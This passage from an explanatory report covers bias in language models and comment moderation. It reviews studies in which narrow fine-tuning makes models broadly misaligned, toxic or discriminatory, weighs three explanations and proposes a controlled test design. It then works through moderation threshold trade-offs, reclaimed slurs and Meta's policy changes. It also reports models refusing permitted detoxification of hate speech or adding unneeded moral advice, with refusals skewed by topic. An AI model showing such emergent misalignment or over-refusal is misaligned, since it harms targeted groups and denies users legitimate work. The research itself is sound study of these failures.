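In a second experiment, which used real data, Bakman and colleagues picked 391 Dolly examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. They paired these with questions about people, such as whether to avoid a disabled or an immigrant job applicant. Models trained on the 391 examples gave more misaligned answers than control models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. A dataset with no harmful sentences can therefore still teach a habit that is unfair when applied to people.

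Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored discrimination and abusive content separately from other kinds of harm. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no rise in harmful behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced no harmful answers to the usual eight questions, but the discrimination score rose by 0.18. The score is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

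shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that discriminated in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning would therefore do so in about 26% afterwards. This is good evidence that a general test can miss discrimination. The score combines all groups, so it does not show which ones suffered. Another limitation is that the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

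### Three explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation for a rise in bias is that the model learns the text's associations, such as which groups appear next to insults. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that bias fell when they removed the hostile and self-praising sentences from the training tweets. Bakman and colleagues' work on context confusion extends the idea from words to actions. They found that their models represented the questions about animals and people similarly, and that making these representations less similar during training usually reduced the discrimination. But associations with groups cannot explain why insecure code has an effect, or why GPT-4o became more toxic after training on wrong trivia answers in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. However, the GPT-4o score reported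 earlier was the highest from several dataset sizes.

Another explanation is that the model loses its safety training, including its training to refuse harmful requests. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a Qwen model: pretrained, instruction-tuned, and fine-tuned on insecure code. The insecure-code version assigned harmful answers about the same probability as the pretrained version did, which suggests that it had returned to its earlier behaviour. However, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had no safety training to lose, and it became much more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. They also found that training a model to stop refusing did not produce the same broad harm.

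Another of Hawkins and colleagues' results is evidence against this explanation. They tested a version of Gemma-2-2B that another developer had altered to refuse less. It produced toxic output 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original model and 6.0% after fine-tuning on Dolly. Reducing refusals was therefore not enough to make this model toxic, although most of the prompts were sentence openings, which a model has little reason to refuse.

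The third explanation is that the model *adopts a hostile character*. During pretraining it learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning on malicious answers makes it write like a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives strong evidence for this. Blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding those directions to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But Bakman and colleagues found almost unrelated directions for their three kinds of context confusion, so a single hostile character does not explain every case. The character also need not be hostile, since *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes how training on one narrow political stance can produce a broad ideology, which could include opinions about groups the data never mentions.

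The three explanations predict different results when the tester changes the data or the starting model.

| Change | Learned associations | Lost safety training | Hostile character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text instead of toxic text | Little rise in toxicity | Similar rise | Little rise |
| Toxic text without identity terms | Smaller gap between groups | No difference | Little difference |
| Prompts about groups the text never mentions | Little change | Return to the pretrained model's treatment | More hostility |
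| Starting model without safety training | Similar effect | No effect | Similar effect |
| Toxic text presented as abuse to recognise | Similar effect | Similar effect | Much smaller effect |

All three effects may occur in the same model. Fine-tuning on forum posts that attack Muslims could teach it a negative association with Muslims, weaken its refusals and make its answers ruder to everyone.

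### A design with controls

A tester can largely separate the effect of toxic data from the effect of fine-tuning itself by fine-tuning three copies of the same model. The first is trained on toxic posts, the second on harmless posts from the same forum, and the third on the toxic posts with identity terms replaced by neutral words such as "those people". The datasets should contain the same number of examples, of similar length, and the training settings should be identical. The invented results below show how to read the comparison.

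| Fine-tuning data | Toxic texts about Muslims | Toxic texts about Christians | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 1 point |
| Harmless posts | 5% | 4% | 4.5% | 1 point |
| Toxic posts | 14% | 9% | 11.5% | 5 points |
| Toxic posts without identity terms | 12% | 11% | 11.5% | 1 point |

Average toxicity rose by ten points after training on the toxic posts and by three after training on the harmless ones, so the toxic content accounts for about seven points. The gap between the groups grew by four points only when the training posts kept their identity terms, which suggests that the model learned to associate those terms with toxicity. Average toxicity also rose without those terms, and that rise needs another explanation, such as the model adopting a hostile character or a generally ruder style.

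People should choose the harmless posts, since a biased classifier would leave out many that mention certain groups. The harmless and toxic posts should mention each group the same number of times. Replacing identity terms doesn't always hide the group, because a post about "those people" and their mosque still identifies Muslims. It can also make the wording unnatural, and making the same replacements in a copy of the harmless posts would show whether that has an effect of its own.

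Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the earlier rule for comparing two versions gives about four runs of each version to detect a four-point difference and 16 to detect a two-point difference.

The tester should count refusals separately from toxic answers. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 provocative prompts, and two of its 20 answers are toxic. After fine-tuning, it refuses only 20, and eight of its 80 answers are toxic. The share of prompts that get a toxic answer has risen from 2% to 8%, although 10% of the answers are toxic in both cases. The prompts that the original model refused may also be the most provocative ones, so the tester should compare toxicity again on the prompts that both versions answered. The tester should also count garbled answers separately, because a scorer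 may mistake them for toxic ones.

A short round of further training could test whether the damage is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 120 examples of secure code or good health advice. They did not test whether this also removes bias against particular groups. If such training reduced average toxicity but left the gap between Muslims and Christians, the model would appear safe again on a general test while still being biased against Muslims.

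## Setting moderation thresholds when errors fall unequally

A site that moderates comments by toxicity score removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless comments, many of them by or about the groups that are targets of abuse. Raising it leaves more of those harmless comments up, along with more of the abuse against those groups. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both.

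### Two groups and two thresholds

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments that mention Muslims and 10,000 that mention Christians. Abusive comments make up 20% of those that mention Muslims and 5% of those that mention Christians. The site's classifier has the same error rates for both groups. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments and misses 20% of abusive ones. At 0.8, it wrongly flags 2% and misses 50%.

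| Comments that mention | Threshold | Harmless comments removed | Abusive comments removed | Abusive comments missed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.5 | 800 | 1,600 | 400 | 67% |
| Muslims | 0.8 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Christians | 0.5 | 950 | 400 | 100 | 30% |
| Christians | 0.8 | 190 | 250 | 250 | 57% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets through 1,400 more harmless comments and 750 more abusive ones. Of those 750, 600 mention Muslims, so the added harm falls mainly on the group that attracts more abuse, even though the classifier treats the two groups alike.

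Real classifiers seldom have error rates this equal across groups. If the false positive rate at 0.5 were 20% for comments that mention Muslims, the strict threshold would remove 1,600 harmless comments about them instead of 800. Muslims would then be worse off than Christians under either threshold.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable flags

At a threshold of 0.5, a flag on a comment that mentions Muslims is right 67% of the time, and a flag on one that mentions Christians only 30% of the time. The error rates are equal, but there is much less abuse of Christians to find, so wrongly flagged comments make up more of the total. If *a* is the share of a group's comments that are abusive, then:

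reliability of flags = a(1 − FNR) ÷ [a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR]

Solving this for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [(1 − reliability) ÷ reliability] × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is 0.25 for Muslims and about 0.053 for Christians. If an operator wants flags to be equally reliable for both groups and the classifier to miss the same share of abuse, the false positive rate must be 4.75 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians. For example, if two thirds of flags are correct and the classifier misses 20% of abuse, it would wrongly flag 10% of harmless comments about Muslims and 2.1% of those about Christians.

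The operator could instead hold the false positive rate at 2% for both groups and still require flags to be right two thirds of the time. The classifier would then have to catch 76% of the abuse that mentions Christians but only 16% of the abuse that mentions Muslims. In general, a classifier can have equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups only if the groups attract abuse at the same rate or it never flags a harmless comment. Abuse rates differed between groups in the Civil Comments data, so real sites can expect this conflict.

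If the site removes flagged comments automatically, the error rates matter more than the reliability of the flags, because they are the chances that a harmless comment is removed or an abusive one stays up. If moderators read every flagged comment first, reliability matters more, because it determines how much of their time they spend on harmless text.

### Harmless speech that gets removed

Drag performers often trade playful insults, which linguists call "mock impoliteness". *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) describes these insults as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. Dias Oliva and colleagues used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States, and a significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity levels than those of white nationalists. Tests of queer slang in *SLAyiNG* also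 found that classifiers often mislabel such language as abuse.

Perspective scores rudeness, so a white nationalist who argues politely for expelling a minority can score low. The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists is good evidence that a toxicity threshold is a poor rule for removing hate speech. But because it measures scores rather than removals, it doesn't show how many posts by drag queens a site would delete.

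*Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) reviews five posts that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed in 2025. It was published by the Oversight Board, an independent body of experts whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. One post promoted a Greek podcast in which a drag queen used a slur for gay men to describe themselves. In another, a Facebook user in Ecuador greeted a friend with a word that can be an insult to indigenous people but is often affectionate there. A third, a video in Hindi, told the story of a 19th-century Dalit revolutionary whose name includes a caste term that Dalits have reclaimed. Only one of the five posts was in English, and Meta restored them all after the Board raised them with the company.

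Meta's rules already allowed these posts. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy lets people use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. This works like a strict threshold because the speaker bears the risk of being misunderstood. That risk will fall most often on speakers whose language or dialect the moderators know least.

Moderators also may not see a post's full context. In *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, the Board describes a series of nine images from Brazil about older lesbian couples. Meta removed an image that contained no slur, while two other images in the series used a reclaimed one. In an earlier case, moderators misjudged a post because their software did not display the whole series.

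These cases show that the errors keep happening, but they can't show how often. Users chose to appeal them, the Board selected them, and its summary decisions cover only cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake.

People who quote abuse to condemn it run a similar risk. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small version of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model released in 2025, on HateCheck texts in several languages. It flagged about 65% of this counter-speech, as well as 52% of the reclaimed slurs in the English set. Someone who quotes a racist message to condemn it may therefore have their post removed while the original stays up elsewhere.

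### Abuse without abusive words

Classifiers also miss abuse that contains no insult. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust. Its text refers to Jews with a juice-box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A strict threshold wouldn't help if the classifier scores the post near zero, and a word list would have to block every use of the emoji.

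Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems both wrongly flag messages and miss abuse because they assess words, while the harm lies in behaviour. Their example is a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell her mother about a chat. It may be an attempt at grooming if the sender is an adult stranger, or concern a surprise present if the sender is an older sibling. A system that sees only the text has to treat both messages alike.

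To test how far current systems rely on surface form, they used two kinds of HateCheck texts in eleven languages: harmless texts that resemble hate, such as counter-speech and friendly mentions of a group, and hateful texts without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives results for three of their five systems in five languages.

| Language | Toxicity classifier: harmless flagged / hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hate missed |
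|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| French | 42% / 54% | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Mandarin | 62% / 19% | 23% / 24% | 61% / 6% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The toxicity classifier ranked hateful texts above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.64, so no threshold can separate the two well. It flagged more harmless texts in the languages where it missed less hate, as expected if its scores were generally higher in some languages than in others.

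The two larger guardrails ranked the texts much better in nine languages but did little better than chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. PolyGuard flagged more harmless texts in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Models that perform better on average can therefore widen the gap between languages.

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 performed reliably worse than individual native-speaker annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless texts as hateful, so they were easy to match.

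The rates in the table are far higher than a site would see on ordinary comments, because the texts are deliberately hard. The guardrails were also built for a different job, screening requests to a chatbot. The paper does not test its main proposal, that detecting behaviour would work better and more evenly than detecting words, and it acknowledges that no suitable test sets exist. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops behaviour-detection systems.

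### Refusing to rewrite hate speech

A site could offer to rewrite a hateful comment politely instead of deleting it, but a language model may refuse to rewrite it. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models about 47,000 English texts from three hate speech datasets and asked them to detoxify each text while preserving its meaning. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or added unnecessary moral advice. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%. Mixtral's rate was 3.7% on one dataset and 32.5% on HateXplain, where many texts name a group.

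The researchers then compared refusals by topic:

bias ratio = topic's share of the refused texts ÷ topic's share of all texts

| Topic of the hateful text | Bias ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

If the models refused 10% of texts on average, these ratios imply that they would refuse roughly 16% of texts about nationality and 8% of those about gender. Sites that relied on rewriting would fail more often on abuse of immigrants or religious minorities, and would probably have to delete it instead.

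Part of the difference may come from how toxic the texts were. The models tended to refuse more toxic texts, and the ratios do not account for toxicity, so the hateful texts about nationality may have been more toxic than the others. The categories are also broad, with a single ratio for all religions. Another language model, Phi-4, assigned the topics and identified the refusals. The models tested were mostly small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B.

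Im and colleagues cut refusals from 11.78% to 1.09% by translating the texts into Chinese, detoxifying the translations and translating them back. But they describe the toxicity and swearing in the results as comparable to the original content. If they mean the original hateful texts, the models translated the abuse without removing much of it.

Whether a model refuses to write political criticism also depends on the target. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI with requests for critical flyers and poems. The models were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict speech.

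### The best case for each aim

Supporters of strict moderation can point out that missed abuse harms innocent people, sometimes offline. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where the Muslim Rohingya minority was the target. A site can restore a wrongly deleted post after an appeal, but it cannot undo an attack. Relying on complaints also leaves victims to report the abuse themselves.

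The case for freedom of expression is strongest when the speaker belongs to a persecuted group. In *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, the Oversight Board repeats a passage from an earlier ruling that calls over-moderation of such speech "a serious and widespread threat to their freedom of expression". When a woman posts about how earlier generations of lesbians had to stay silent, removing her post silences her too. Most users never appeal to an outside body, so restoring posts afterwards helps only a few of them.

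At its simplest, equal treatment means that a harmless comment should have the same risk of removal whichever group it mentions. A Muslim who writes about a family meal has no influence over how many strangers abuse Muslims that day, so it would be unjust for that abuse to raise the chance that her comment is removed. This argument favours equal false positive rates over flags that are equally likely to be correct for each group.

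Consistent moderation lets users predict what they may say, but human moderators are often inconsistent. In the case that led to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), Instagram had removed a post by an account about queer narratives in Arab history. According to a copy of the decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, a third moderator restored the post on appeal, a fourth removed it again after another user reported it, and a fifth upheld the removal. All of them spoke fluent Arabic. Meta (2026) argues that AI can apply human judgment more consistently across billions of posts. This is plausible for repeated reviews of the same post, but in the identity swaps described earlier, some models judged the same sentence differently depending on the group it named.

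Cost matters because money spent on one safeguard isn't available for another. A volunteer-run forum can't pay people to read every doubtful comment, and a large platform that automates its easy decisions can assign more Arabic or Hindi speakers to the hard ones. Automation also spares moderators some of the psychological harm of reading and watching abuse all day. A cheap system serves these purposes only if the operator reinvests the savings.

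### Ways to act on a score

A single threshold for everyone is easy to apply and explain, but it can be stricter for some groups than for others. In the eleven-language test, the toxicity classifier typically gave harmless texts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 was far stricter for Portuguese speakers.

Separate thresholds can correct such differences in scale, and they can also reflect a judgment about harm. Suppose the operator in the worked example considers a missed abusive comment twice as bad as a wrongful removal, and so counts two harm points for the first and one for the second. For comments that mention Muslims, the strict threshold then results in 800 + 2 × 400 = 1,600 points, and the loose one in 160 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,160. For Christians, the strict threshold results in 1,150 points and the loose one in 690. The operator would do the least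 total harm with a threshold of 0.5 for Muslims and 0.8 for Christians.

That choice follows from one consistent set of values, but it removes 10% of harmless comments about Muslims and only 2% of those about Christians. Many Muslims would reasonably see this as discrimination, even though it is meant to protect them. Separate thresholds are easier to defend when they bring the false positive rates closer together. Using them also requires a reliable way to tell which group a comment mentions, and a rule for comments that mention several.

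An operator who sets many thresholds should expect some differences in measured error rates by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 texts per language would show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages. Detecting one language whose true error rate is 10 points higher takes about 200 texts per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmless and abusive texts.

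Human review of uncertain cases is the most promising compromise in the worked example. If the site automatically removes comments scoring above 0.8 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.8 to moderators, the moderators have 2,150 comments to read. If they judge 90% of these correctly, the totals for both groups together would be as follows.

| Method | Harmless comments removed | Abusive comments missed | Comments to review |
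|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 1,750 | 500 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 350 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Review between 0.5 and 0.8 | 490 | 575 | 2,150 |

At 30 seconds per comment, the review takes about 18 hours. The Arabic case suggests that the 90% figure is too high for reclaimed slurs, and moderators who misread African American English would reintroduce that bias. Moderators need to see the whole conversation and know the dialect. The review also doesn't cover abuse that scores below 0.5 or harmless comments that score above 0.8. For those harmless comments, the Oversight Board has recommended that Meta let users state in an appeal that their post falls under an exception, and that people review those appeals first.

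Ranking avoids deletion by showing comments with high toxicity scores lower on the page. A wrongly scored comment stays available, but its author may never learn why nobody replied and so have nothing to appeal. Abuse also remains visible to anyone who scrolls far enough, including its target. Ranking suits rudeness better than threats, and it is more sensitive than deletion to small biases in the scores.

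A site can also keep the comment and tell its author what is wrong with it. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with lists of derogatory terms that describe both their offensive and harmless uses. Human evaluators found the combination better than a language model alone in English, French and Greek. But the system flags a text if either of two separate checks finds hate, which tends to increase false positives. It also analyzes only the text, although whether some reclaimed slurs are offensive depends on who is speaking.

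Communities can set their own rules where they know what their members mean. A queer forum can allow words that a newspaper's comment section bans. Meta also varies its rules, but sets them centrally, with separate lists of slurs for different markets. In 2022 the Oversight Board asked Meta to explain how it audits these lists, and whether a ban covers posts from a region, posts about it or all posts by its users. But the majority in a community may be the people abusing a minority, so local control works best with a minimum standard that no community can lower, such as a ban on threats.

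A sensible starting point for most sites is to remove posts automatically above a high threshold, have people who know the language review posts with uncertain scores, and check both error rates separately for each group. A small site that can't afford review should probably choose the higher threshold and respond quickly to reports, unless its users face a serious risk of violence.

### How Meta strikes the balance

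Meta rewrote its hate speech rules on 7 January 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The new policy allows people to call others mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, and gives political and religious debate as the reason. It still bans slurs, comparisons of people to animals and calls for general exclusion. An earlier version also prohibited statements that a group does not exist and expressions such as "I despise", but the current lists of prohibited content include neither.

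Such a policy change alters what counts as an error. Meta used to count a post calling gay people mentally ill as missed abuse if it stayed up, but would now count removing it as a mistake. Meta's error rate could therefore improve while gay users see more hostility.

Meta also focused its automated enforcement on illegal and severe content, such as terrorism and fraud, and began to rely more on user reports for other violations, including hateful conduct. Fortune reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, found this change more worrying than the end of its fact-checking programme. User reports aren't neutral either, since one led Meta to remove the Arabic post again. The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* quotes later rulings in which the Oversight Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and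 published nothing about any prior review of their effect on human rights.

The first figures after the change appeared good for free expression but somewhat worse for protecting users. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* says that Meta reported half as many moderation mistakes, while bullying, harassment and violent content increased on Facebook. Social Media Today later pointed out that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. In the worked example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts wrongful removals by 80% without any improvement in the classifier.

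Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that users produced in a quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That could still be more than a hundred million items. The share of enforcement actions that were correct is a more useful figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. This figure measures how reliable flags are, averaged over all kinds of content.

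Overall accuracy can be high even when many decisions affecting one group are wrong. Suppose Meta takes a million moderation actions, of which 10,000 concern reclaimed slurs. If 60% of those and 8.5% of the rest are wrong, overall accuracy is still 91%. In 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that people could compare across languages or regions. By June 2026 Meta had launched a new measurement system but had not released the data.

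In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for much of this work once the systems consistently outperformed its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement includes no such result for hateful conduct. Meta also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but PolyGuard's results in Arabic, one of its training languages, are a reason to ask how accurate they are in each language. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta was speeding up the change and intended to send most reviews to language models by the end of the year.

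The Oversight Board opened a public consultation on the use of language models in content moderation on 1 October 2026. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), its announcement of the consultation, the Board expects these models to reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and help in languages with few resources. It also warns about bias, invented output, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. The Board asks how platforms should route uncertain cases to people, handle appeals and audit the models. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system but has not yet published findings.

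Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act set legal duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as Sabadin and colleagues note. Very large platforms must also publish transparency reports twice a year, which Meta cites in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) as a reason for moving its other reports to the same schedule. Meta's reports under the Act include requests from member states and reports from users and "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices get priority. EU users can also ask Meta to remove content that they believe breaks their country's hate speech laws, even if Meta's rules allow it.

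None of these duties specifies which threshold a platform should use or how many wrongful removals are acceptable. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require risk assessments that report performance separately for each language a platform serves. This would reveal a system that performs poorly in Arabic, but the average for Arabic would still combine results for queer users who reclaim a slur with results for people who use it against them.
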